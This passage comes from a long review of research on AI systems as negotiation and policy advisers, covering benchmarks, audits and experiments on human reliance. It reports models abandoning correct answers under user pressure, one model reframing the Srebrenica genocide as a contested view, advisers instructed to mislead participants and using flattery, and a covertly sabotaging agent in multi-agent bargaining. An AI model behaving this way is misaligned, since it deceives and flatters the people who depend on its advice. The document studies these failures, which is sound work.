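Adding the paragraph raised the average score by 17.3 points, while a year of new versions raised it by 10.4. ChatGPT's 2025 version with the paragraph outscored its 2026 version without it by almost 13 points. The scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the system, and a negotiator who writes a different request may get much better or worse advice than the advice that was tested.

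The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the paragraph of instructions. IFIT drew the instructions from its own scoring dimensions, so they reflected the criteria used to judge the answers. It also compared results from two scenarios with original scores from three. If the Sudan scenario was unusually hard, dropping it would have raised the average even without the new instructions. The raters also scored IFIT's twelve new answers as a separate batch, with no old answers mixed in to show whether their standards had shifted.

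Most of the gain came from the dimensions on which the systems had been weakest. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that scores rose from 0.18 to 4.65 for asking about context, from 0.06 to 2.82 for asking about goals, and from 2.19 to 5.80 for warning of risks. These three increases make up nearly 11 of the 17.3 points gained. The other seven dimensions rose by less than one point each on average. The systems could evidently already ask questions and give warnings but did not do so unprompted. It is much less clear whether their recommendations became any sounder.

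The paragraph raised ChatGPT's score by 35 points and DeepSeek's by 30, but raised the other four systems' scores by only about 10 on average. After the retest, IFIT still called the systems, including the two that had passed, unreliable as a direct source of advice.

All these scores go out of date quickly. On 6 August 2026, a week before IFIT published its second study, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new default model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). Unless IFIT tested ChatGPT during that week, its score is for a version those users no longer get by default. IFIT has also not published scores for the models that followed in September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

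### Conversations in which the user pushes

IFIT scored single replies, but negotiators usually ask follow-up questions, and an adviser that starts well may give in when questioned further. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine configurations of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI in three-turn conversations. The test assessed conflict sensitivity, the aid-work principle that anyone acting in a fragile setting should first consider whether the action will deepen divisions between groups. Insensitive answers included presenting genocide denial as a legitimate viewpoint and failing to notice an ethnic slur in the user's question.

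An AI model wrote fifteen scenarios based on real conflicts, and a peacebuilding practitioner reviewed them. Kryshtal used each scenario in a basic form and five variations, making 90 conversations for each configuration. In one variation the user pressed for a "balanced" or "neutral" account, and in another the user claimed to be a journalist, aid worker or other professional. The other three changed the region, the period or the use of coded language. A second AI model played the user, adapting its questions to the answers, and then scored each conversation from 1 to 10. Kryshtal counted a score of 7 or more as a failure.

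Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4. Pressure for balance raised them the most. GPT-4o-mini failed 13% of the basic scenarios and all of the pressured ones, while Grok 4 and the standard version of DeepSeek-V3.2 each rose from 20% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, which works through a problem before answering, failed 7% of both. Each of these percentages comes from fifteen conversations, so 87% is thirteen failures and 7% is one. The increase from three failures to thirteen is too large to dismiss as chance, but small differences between models are not informative.

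In one conversation, a user editing a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre said that some Serbian partners objected to the word "genocide" in the title, and asked for the question to appear open. Two international courts have found that the massacre was genocide. Grok 4 retitled the document "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the legal finding to a later section, as one perspective among others. A mediator might deliberately choose such a title to keep a delegation at the table. But she would need to know that she was departing from a court's finding, and an adviser that simply complies doesn't warn her of the consequences.

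Longer reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4's overall failure rate from 17% to 8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 26% to 20%, but it was not a reliable fix, since DeepSeek still failed 80% of the pressured scenarios. The models did worst on two familiar conflicts, Israel–Palestine and Russia–Ukraine, while their results on Rwanda and the Great Lakes were consistently among their best. Kryshtal suggests this is because models know older conflicts mainly from scholarship and tribunals, and current ones from competing news accounts, but the study did not test this.

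This scoring has a weakness that IFIT's does not, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models under test. Any blind spot it has will affect both its answers and its marks. Five runs of the judge on the same transcripts agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the judge is consistent, but repeated runs would also repeat its errors. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample without seeing the judge's marks, which is a more independent check, although Kryshtal describes that validation as still expanding. All the conversations were in English and took place in April 2026, before the newest models existed.

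### Changing one detail of the question

Nobody can look up the right opening offer in a salary negotiation, so auditors ask the AI the same question repeatedly with one detail changed. If the detail should make no difference but the advice changes, at least one of the answers is flawed, even if nobody knows which.

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening offer to make for a graduate joining Google as a programme manager. They varied the graduate's pronouns (four conditions), university (fifty) and degree subject (nineteen), and wrote each question in the voice of both the employee and the employer, which made 7,600 prompts. They sent each prompt thirteen times to each version. The 395,200 queries cost $107.60 in total.

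All four versions recommended different salaries depending on the graduate's pronouns. The differences were statistically significant, but with almost 100,000 answers per version, even a trivial difference can be significant. The gaps by gender were smaller than those by university and subject, though many of the university and subject patterns did not hold across versions. The researchers called the results for fictional and fraudulent universities "wildly inconsistent".

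The largest gaps were between versions of ChatGPT and between the employee's and the employer's voice. The gap between voices may be reasonable, because an employee has good reason to open high and an employer to open low, and a competent adviser would tell them different things. The gap between versions is harder to defend, because neither the candidate nor the job has changed. It also affects ordinary users. In mid-2024, ChatGPT moved people on the free plan to an older model after about ten questions in three hours, so a graduate could ask the same question twice in an afternoon and get advice from two different models.

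An adviser's recommendations can also depend on who the other side appears to be. Geiger and colleagues built on an earlier audit in which ChatGPT 4 advised buyers and suggested much lower first offers when the seller had a name more common among women or Black people. A buyer who followed that advice might save money or insult the seller, but either way she would not learn that the name had affected the figure.

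ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) found that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in force, but only about 34% when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. Questions about recipes and home heating produced no clear bias. If the pattern extends to commercial terms, a chatbot may favour a 60-day payment period more when a supplier asks whether to "keep" it than when a supplier asks whether to "introduce" it. An audit of this kind shows that wording affects the answer, but not which answer is better, because there can be sound reasons to prefer an existing arrangement, such as the cost of changing it.

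The same limit applies to tests of foreign policy advice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gave several AI models 400 scenarios written by international relations scholars and collected more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some widely used models favoured escalation in a crisis markedly more than others. All the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. On questions about cooperation, they all strongly preferred cooperative approaches, particularly for the United States and Britain.

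These results show which way each model leans, but the benchmark has no answer key to show whether the advice is good. If one model recommends escalation more often than its rivals, its advice may be reckless or right. A difference between countries is also ambiguous, because France and China have different forces, allies and interests, and good advice would take these into account. The choice of model may tilt the advice a diplomat gets before she has given it any facts about the case. She could compare two models known to lean in different directions, but averaging their leanings wouldn't give her evidence about what the other government will do.

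### Forecasts scored against events

Forecasts are different because events eventually supply the answer. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Suppose an AI system gives a 70% probability that a buyer has a second supplier. It scores 0.09 if the buyer has one and 0.49 if not. If the system makes many such claims and 70% of them are true, its average score is 0.21. A system that answered 95% on the same cases would average 0.27, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, because squaring the error makes confident mistakes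 count heavily.

A forecast needs more than good calibration to be useful. Suppose a second system sorts the same buyers into two equal groups and correctly assigns 95% to one and 45% to the other. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores about 0.15, and only the second gives the seller a reason to treat buyers differently.

The main technical difficulty is that a model's training text may include reports of the event it is supposed to predict, and telling it to ignore them does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), instructions to disregard everything after a given date closed only 48% of the gap between models that had seen the outcome and models that had not. Models trained for reasoning had the largest remaining gaps, although their written reasoning looked the cleanest. They produced plausible arguments that led to the answer they had memorised. A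 negotiator who tests an AI adviser on famous past negotiations may therefore greatly overestimate how well it predicts.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided the problem by using a war that began after the models' training ended. The researchers, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the University of Maryland, picked eleven moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the first American and Israeli strikes to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. At each moment, they gave the models only the news published up to then and asked three to five questions, 42 in all, whose answers they could later check against events. They also asked five broader questions about the course of the war.

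The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on politics. They reasoned well about material constraints and the costs each side had already sunk into military preparations, and some anticipated the escalation before the fighting started. They were less consistent about political signals, unstable leadership and situations with many actors. They first predicted rapid containment, but shifted towards predicting a long regional conflict as the news came in. These results support the specificity that Lee and See describe. A negotiator might rely on such a system to estimate how a port closure would affect fuel prices, but much less to interpret a new leader's conciliatory speech.

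Li and colleagues do not present the work as a forecasting benchmark, and it would be a weak one. Even with 42 unrelated yes-or-no questions, a 70% success rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. These questions all concern eight days of one war, so a model that misjudged one government's intentions could get several wrong. The researchers also chose the turning points after they had happened, and asking whether a particular kind of escalation will follow may itself give the model a hint. The war was still going on when they wrote, and they treat some answers as "not yet" rather than "no".

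Earlier studies that they review give other reasons for caution. ForecastBench, an ongoing test using questions whose answers are not yet known, found that the LLMs of 2024 did substantially worse than expert human forecasters. EvolveCast, from 2025, found that models given new evidence usually changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently. Newer models may be better at both forecasting and updating. A system that revises too little would be awkward to rely on during talks, when a negotiator has new information after each session and wants to know how much it should change her view.

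Forecast scoring also covers only some of the questions a negotiator asks. Researchers can score a prediction that parliament will ratify a treaty by June or that a seller will accept €90,000, because they can see whether it happens, but they can score an estimate of the seller's lowest acceptable price only if he reveals it. Scores from public events may be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on such private matters, since a model can learn a good deal about an oil market from news reports but usually nothing about one landowner's finances.

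### An adviser that takes the asker's side

An adviser in a dispute usually hears only one side's account. If a sycophantic AI system accepts that account too readily, it will misjudge the other side in the direction the asker already favours. Suppose the seller of the printing press tells the system that the buyer is bluffing about having a tight budget, when the buyer's limit really is €65,000. If the system agrees that it sounds like a bluff and suggests holding out for €72,000, the seller loses the sale. He gets no warning because the advice matches his own opinion.

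Sycophancy is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. In a 2026 study by UNESCO and University College London, researchers objected to correct answers that fifteen AI models had given to climate questions. All fifteen gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection, according to Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. The report does not give results for each model. Illingworth tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using false claims about climate change. Only ChatGPT gave in, after he claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per system is a small sample, but the results suggest that susceptibility differs between systems and between kinds of pressure. Some models in Kryshtal's test also failed more often when the user claimed a profession, including GPT-4o-mini, which failed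 53% of those scenarios.

A negotiator can easily apply such pressure without intending to. She may say "I've dealt with these people for ten years and they never walk away" only as background. If the system then drops a correct warning that they might walk away this time, her remark has removed the most useful part of the advice. But a system that never changed its answer would be no better, because she sometimes knows something it doesn't. The system should change its answer in response to evidence and not mere insistence, but researchers often can't tell the two apart when the question is about a private counterpart.

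Kryshtal's results on pressure for balance are ambiguous in the same way. Sycophancy could explain them, and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested and one with a reputation for flattery, collapsed most sharply. But the models may also have learned too little about when balance is harmful, or learned from general training that balanced answers are good. Kryshtal says the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

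For disputes between people, the closest measurement comes from workplaces. The Tribune's *AI gives worse workplace advice to employees with less power* summarises a report by the company Cloverleaf, which collected 75 responses from AI models to people who described a conflict at work. The models scored 3.5 out of 5 for constructively challenging the asker's account when the asker had authority over the other person, but 2.1 when the asker had less power. In two scenarios about a boss, 60% of the responses described the boss as the problem and 3% offered a more generous interpretation. Of 638 pieces of advice, Cloverleaf counted three that encouraged a real investment in the relationship.

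In the conflicts with managers, 27 of 30 responses also raised leaving the job as an option. This is partly ordinary negotiation advice, since an employee who updates her CV and looks at other teams learns what her best alternative is. But the advice is a mistake if the system is wrong about the boss and she leaves a job that a conversation would have improved.

Cloverleaf's figures do not prove that the advice was wrong. Sometimes the boss is at fault, and there was no independent account of who was to blame. A weaker party may also need advice on self-protection more than a stronger one, so sensible caution could partly explain the gap between 3.5 and 2.1. The sample was small and covered particular model versions on a single day.

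A fairer test would put the same dispute to the system twice, once from each side. Geiger and colleagues did this with salaries, but the two parties' opening offers should differ anyway. The two replies should match when a question has a single answer, such as whether a delivery clause covers a strike or what similar presses sell for. If the seller and the buyer are each advised that the clause plainly protects them, at least one of them has bad advice. The gap between the replies would measure how far the system tilts toward the side asking, even if nobody knows the right answer. A flattering adviser may also be more persuasive, but measuring that requires people as well as models.

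### When an accurate reading does not lead to a better deal

Sycophancy can distort an adviser's reading of the other side, but even an accurate reading may not help much if no one acts on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this among AI agents that bargained with one another without a human user. Five agents negotiated over five issues in each game, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly aimed to make the talks fail and disguised its obstruction as principled bargaining. After each game, the other agents rated how much they trusted each counterpart and carried these ratings into the next game.

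The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but without guidance on how to use the ratings, they did not reach significantly more agreements than agents that kept no ratings. When Sarker and colleagues told them explicitly how to use trust in their decisions, agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points. The "trust–agreement gap" is the researchers' term for the agreements lost when agents don't make the best use of the available trust. We can't tell from the experiment whether a human negotiator would use an accurate warning better than these agents did or would also ignore it.

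A higher agreement rate does not always mean better agreements. Before the researchers introduced any trust ratings, GPT-5.4-Mini without its reasoning mode reached a deal in 99.5% of games. In about two-thirds of them, a party accepted terms worse than its best alternative.

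## Experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is

Test scores for AI systems rarely cover a negotiator's own system, wording and kind of question, so she has to learn from experience how far to rely on her adviser. Psychologists study this by giving people a series of questions and an adviser whose accuracy the experimenters control, then observing whether people come to follow a good adviser more than a bad one. With conversational AI, this depends mainly on whether someone tells them afterwards which advice was right.

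### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. They used thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were so hard that participants got about half right, no better than guessing. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

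The first four of the five conversations gave the adviser a track record. In Experiment 1, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer in all four conversations, two of them or none. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not spot a bad adviser by counting disagreements. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

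The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had little confidence about, and the adviser was right about it half the time.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, so differences between the groups could not be explained by recruiting different kinds of people, as they could in the first two experiments. It also made the adviser's task on the last question harder, by having it argue for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without a reason.

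This table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

| | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
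| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser with the good record. Without it, the record made no significant difference in either experiment.

Even with feedback, participants did not fully learn how reliable the adviser was. In Experiment 1, 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, although people so unsure of their answers would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. In Experiment 3, the advice on the last question was always wrong, so the 67% who followed a previously perfect adviser gave up a correct answer that they had been nearly certain of. Their trust was reasonable given the adviser's record, but it led them to accept its first mistake.

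A good record multiplied the odds of following the adviser by about eight in conversation and about five with hints, but the difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that participants may simply have learned that the adviser's answers were a useful clue, without developing personal trust through the conversations. Conversation was more persuasive overall, persuading 42% of participants, compared with 17% for hints.

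In Experiment 1, the adviser was right half the time. In the first conversation it persuaded more than 77% of the participants who disagreed with it, and in the fourth it persuaded 54%. Jones and colleagues infer that people start with high trust in an AI adviser and lose it when they learn of its errors. If they never learn of the errors, they have little reason to become more cautious.

### Doubts that did not change behaviour

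People may have learned something without feedback even where the difference was not significant. About 97 participants in Experiment 3 had a conversation and no feedback, so the ten-point gap between 38% and 48% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The true difference could be a modest advantage for the reliable adviser. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone followed the adviser, so a good record could hardly have increased reliance, but a bad record could have reduced it substantially and did not.

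Participants also noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48% when it argued for a false one. In the last conversation, people who had resisted false claims still relied on the adviser as much as people who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that those who resisted may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

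Participants' opinions of the adviser shifted somewhat more than their behaviour. After Experiment 2, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong, giving the reliable adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0. Ratings of whether they would follow its advice in a real situation also favoured the reliable adviser, but not significantly. In Experiment 3, people without feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong as more deceptive, yet followed it at least as often. People who had often agreed with an adviser may have rated it more kindly afterwards, so their behaviour may explain some of these differences.

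Even with feedback, participants' behaviour still did not match their opinion of the adviser. In Experiment 1, participants rated the reliability of the adviser that was never right at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them adopted its last answer.

Participants were also poor at working out why the advice was wrong. They thought the adviser was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them, when in fact the researchers had instructed it to mislead. A negotiator whose system has a hidden bias, for instance because the other side supplied it, may assume that its bad advice comes from missing information and try to correct it by supplying more.

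The experiments did not test what happens when people check the AI's answers against other sources. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded those who admitted to consulting outside sources. The no-feedback result therefore applies to people who have no information beyond the conversation. A negotiator who asks an AI system about a tariff and then looks it up gets feedback from the lookup.

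### How people once managed without feedback

Earlier researchers had found that people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the answers. One such study, *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), examined how advisers acquire a reputation. Participants estimated the years of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Jones and colleagues recount three ways participants could judge the quality of such advice from the advice itself. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has no idea. A guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution shows ignorance. A guess of 1778 is close enough to the correct year, 1787, to prompt whatever the participant partly remembers.

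An answer of A or B reveals much less than a date does. An AI system can also make a poor answer sound reasonable by inventing an explanation, whereas a bare date comes with none.

In the first experiment in Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), 46 people judged which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. They then heard from one of four virtual advisers, who differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Only half of the participants got feedback, but both groups valued the more accurate advisers.

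The people without feedback could do this because agreement carries information. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser, judging independently, is right with probability b, then on a question with two options they agree with probability:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. At that level, a person agrees with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, but this is still visible over many trials. People can distinguish advisers better by giving more weight to cases in which they feel sure, because they then have more reason to think that anyone who disagrees is wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung found that this confidence-weighted rule captured the main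 patterns in their data.

The same formula shows why the method would have failed with Jones and colleagues' questions. When a is 0.5, the probability of agreement is 0.5 for every adviser, however accurate. The participants in that study were right about half the time on the survey, and on exactly half of the questions chosen for the first four conversations. The researchers also fixed the rate of agreement, which they give as a reason for the different result. Weighting by confidence would not have helped, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

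How much a negotiator can learn about an adviser from whether it agrees with her depends on how well she knows the subject. She is usually right about her own company's costs, so an adviser that often contradicts her about them is probably a poor source on that subject. She may do little better than guess at the other side's limit, so she learns almost nothing about the adviser when it agrees with her guess.

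Agreement can also mislead a negotiator about an adviser's reliability. In Pescetelli and Yeung's later experiments, advisers' judgments were not independent of participants' own, and participants who got no feedback overrated advisers who shared their errors. A sycophantic AI system that echoes a negotiator's view can look reliable for the same reason, especially when she is confident.

### True claims, flattery and effort

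People would need less feedback if false advice were harder to defend than true advice. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had a weak advantage, which depended on how confident people were beforehand. They pooled the first and last conversations with AI advisers from all four experiments, excluding conversations in which the adviser's record was tied to whether its current claim was true. When the adviser disagreed with the participant, it succeeded 81% of the time with true claims and 71% with false ones.

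In the study's model, the truth's advantage was about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The difference arose almost entirely because participants who were confident and right were harder to mislead. With one-line hints the truth had no advantage, which suggests that people needed to hear the argument to find its flaws. But people tend to consult an AI system about things they don't already know, where the truth has hardly any advantage.

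Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Jones and colleagues had a second AI model label the tactics in each conversation, after checking its labels against those of two researchers. An adviser that flattered the participant in its opening message had about 2.5 times the odds of success, even after the researchers allowed for features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it disagreed. The experiment didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about the conversations may partly explain the association. GPT-5, used in Experiment 4, flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but it was still highly persuasive.

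People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they like to think hard about things, were somewhat better at resisting the adviser. It succeeded about four percentage points less often with participants who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting, although they did answer the survey questions more accurately. Most of these students were far from expert, so the result is weak evidence about whether a trade lawyer could catch an error in a draft clause. It does suggest that people with some familiarity with a subject still need to work through the argument.

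### AI against human advisers

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people trust machines too little or too much. Some experiments have found "algorithm aversion", where people tend to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgement despite evidence that the machine is better. Others have found "algorithm appreciation", where people tend to prefer the machine's advice. The older experiments mostly used numerical forecasts or simple choices.

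In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in conversation. They retained 386 adults recruited online. Of these, 263 received advice from either GPT-5 or one of the other 123 participants, and all of them got feedback. Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time.

A good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones. On the last question, 90% of participants followed an AI adviser that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

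The human advisers were ordinary participants, so this result does not show that people prefer AI advice to expert human advice. They had to defend an assigned answer, which in 48% of conversations was not the one they had chosen themselves. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Participants who learned that such an adviser had been right may have doubted that the adviser understood why.

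The experiment also does not isolate people's attitude to machines, because the instructions did not say whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Even so, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 judged it to be an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and arrived just as quickly. The AI's advantage could come from better arguments, a preference for AI or both. The experiment did not compare the AI with a colleague who knows the industry, which would be a fairer comparison for a negotiator.

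### Learning what an adviser's confidence means

Five conversations give people little time to learn an adviser's habits. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people fifty trials with immediate feedback. On each trial, participants briefly saw moving coloured dots, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They had to judge whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so the only useful clue was how its confidence related to its accuracy.

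Li and Steyvers distorted that relationship in different ways for different groups. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and end.

| AI's stated confidence | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People judged the overconfident adviser less accurately than the standard one at first, but about as accurately by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to judge, and 44% of participants in that group never reached 60% accuracy in the later trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. A negotiator would face a similar problem if her AI system hedged its accurate statements about customs law but confidently made unfounded claims about the other side's intentions.

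Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own belief that it is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in the AI's confidence. The model's estimates for an average participant at the start were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI claims 80% confidence, a person with these values believes there is an 83% chance it is right.

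If the answer turns out to be wrong, the person compares the outcome (0) with the belief (0.83) and adjusts both b and w in proportion to the error. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, b falls to 0.52 and w to 0.58, and the next claim of 80% confidence produces a belief of 0.79. Each mistake has a small effect, but the effects of dozens can add up to a large change. If the person doesn't learn the outcome, the belief in this model doesn't change. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants used their own confidence in place of the missing outcome.

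The task was unusually easy to learn from, because feedback came within moments and an ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. When feedback is scarcer, people fall back on rules of thumb that can cause both overreliance and underreliance, according to earlier research that *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews.

### Security decisions

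Students answering physics puzzles have little at stake and no relevant training. Experiments on security decisions are somewhat closer to the work of people who advise governments, although they measure reliance in a single session and do not track learning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

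Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results fitted this pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. But this measure counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 16% figure could mean that the most knowledgeable people rejected bad advice, or that they ignored good advice too.

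Whether people favored a human or an AI adviser also depended on how the adviser was described. People switched most often for a human when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", but more often for an AI when it was described as still in testing. The same person may therefore show algorithm aversion in one setting and algorithm appreciation in another.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and it separated right from wrong advice. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the survey group did so in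 9.0%. Cadets rejected the AI's right answer in 44.4%, and the survey group did so in 45.1%.

These percentages understate how often people made each error when they could, because each is a share of all rounds with a disagreement, including those in which that error was impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates are that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. If the AI was right in about half of the disagreements, both groups rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct answers. Some participants may have been confident in what they saw, which the experiment could not distinguish from distrust of the AI.

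Underreliance was by far the more common error, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The aircraft advice was a bare recommendation rather than a conversation, and participants could compare the picture with a guide. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a real case in which rejecting a machine was disastrous, because they say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

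The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible outside the laboratory, but the experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was no guide to its accuracy, and the cadets had no way to test the description.

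It is also unclear whether military training explains why the cadets made fewer errors. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. The cadets were volunteers from one course, mostly men, and had done better in practice rounds (77% correct, against 52% for the public). They still made fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but this adjustment could not remove every difference between an academy class and a nine-country survey.

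### From quiz questions to negotiations

Unlike these participants, negotiators may have staff and days to check a claim, and they can lose money or a treaty by relying on a bad answer. Jones and colleagues paid no bonus for accuracy, so their participants had little reason to make an effort. They also instructed their AI advisers to persuade, using false statements if necessary. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake but has not been told to mislead may hedge, or give way when a user objects, and so do less damage.

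On the other hand, the best and worst advisers in these experiments differed far more in reliability than any two a negotiator is likely to meet. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question and another is right 80% of the time. The first will answer five questions in a row correctly 77% of the time, and the second 33% of the time. A perfect record over five questions is therefore only weak evidence that a negotiator has the better system, even if she learns the correct answer to every question.

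She will usually learn fewer answers than that, because some arrive months later and bargaining hides some errors. Jones and colleagues compared only complete, authoritative feedback with no feedback, so their results do not show how much people learn from late or ambiguous evidence.

Most of the feedback she does get will concern facts, not the other side's limit. If an AI system does well on the facts, she may come to trust its judgement of people too, with no evidence that this judgement is as good. None of these experiments gave people feedback on one kind of question and withheld it on another, so how far trust carries over remains untested.

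## Experiments in which people bargain with AI advice

The value of advice in a negotiation depends not only on whether it is right, as in a quiz, but also on how the other side responds, so a fuller test has to let people bargain. In *Choose Your Agent*, a preprint, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 243 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

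Each player started with ten chips in each of four colours. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but the values of the other colours were private and differed between players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided separately whether to accept. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. Each player made three proposals per game and earned a bonus that depended on their own gains.

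Suppose one player values red chips at 80 cents and another values them at 20. If the first gives four green chips for four of the second player's red ones, each gains $1.20, and the joint surplus is $2.40. Trading eight for eight would double that surplus. A group that makes only small, cautious trades therefore misses much of the possible surplus.

Each group played three games in random order, with a different form of help in each. All three forms ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended an offer or a reply and gave a reason, and the player could use, change or ignore the recommendation. The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change it. Players could also act without the AI on any turn, and the others in their group could not tell whether they had used it.

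| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
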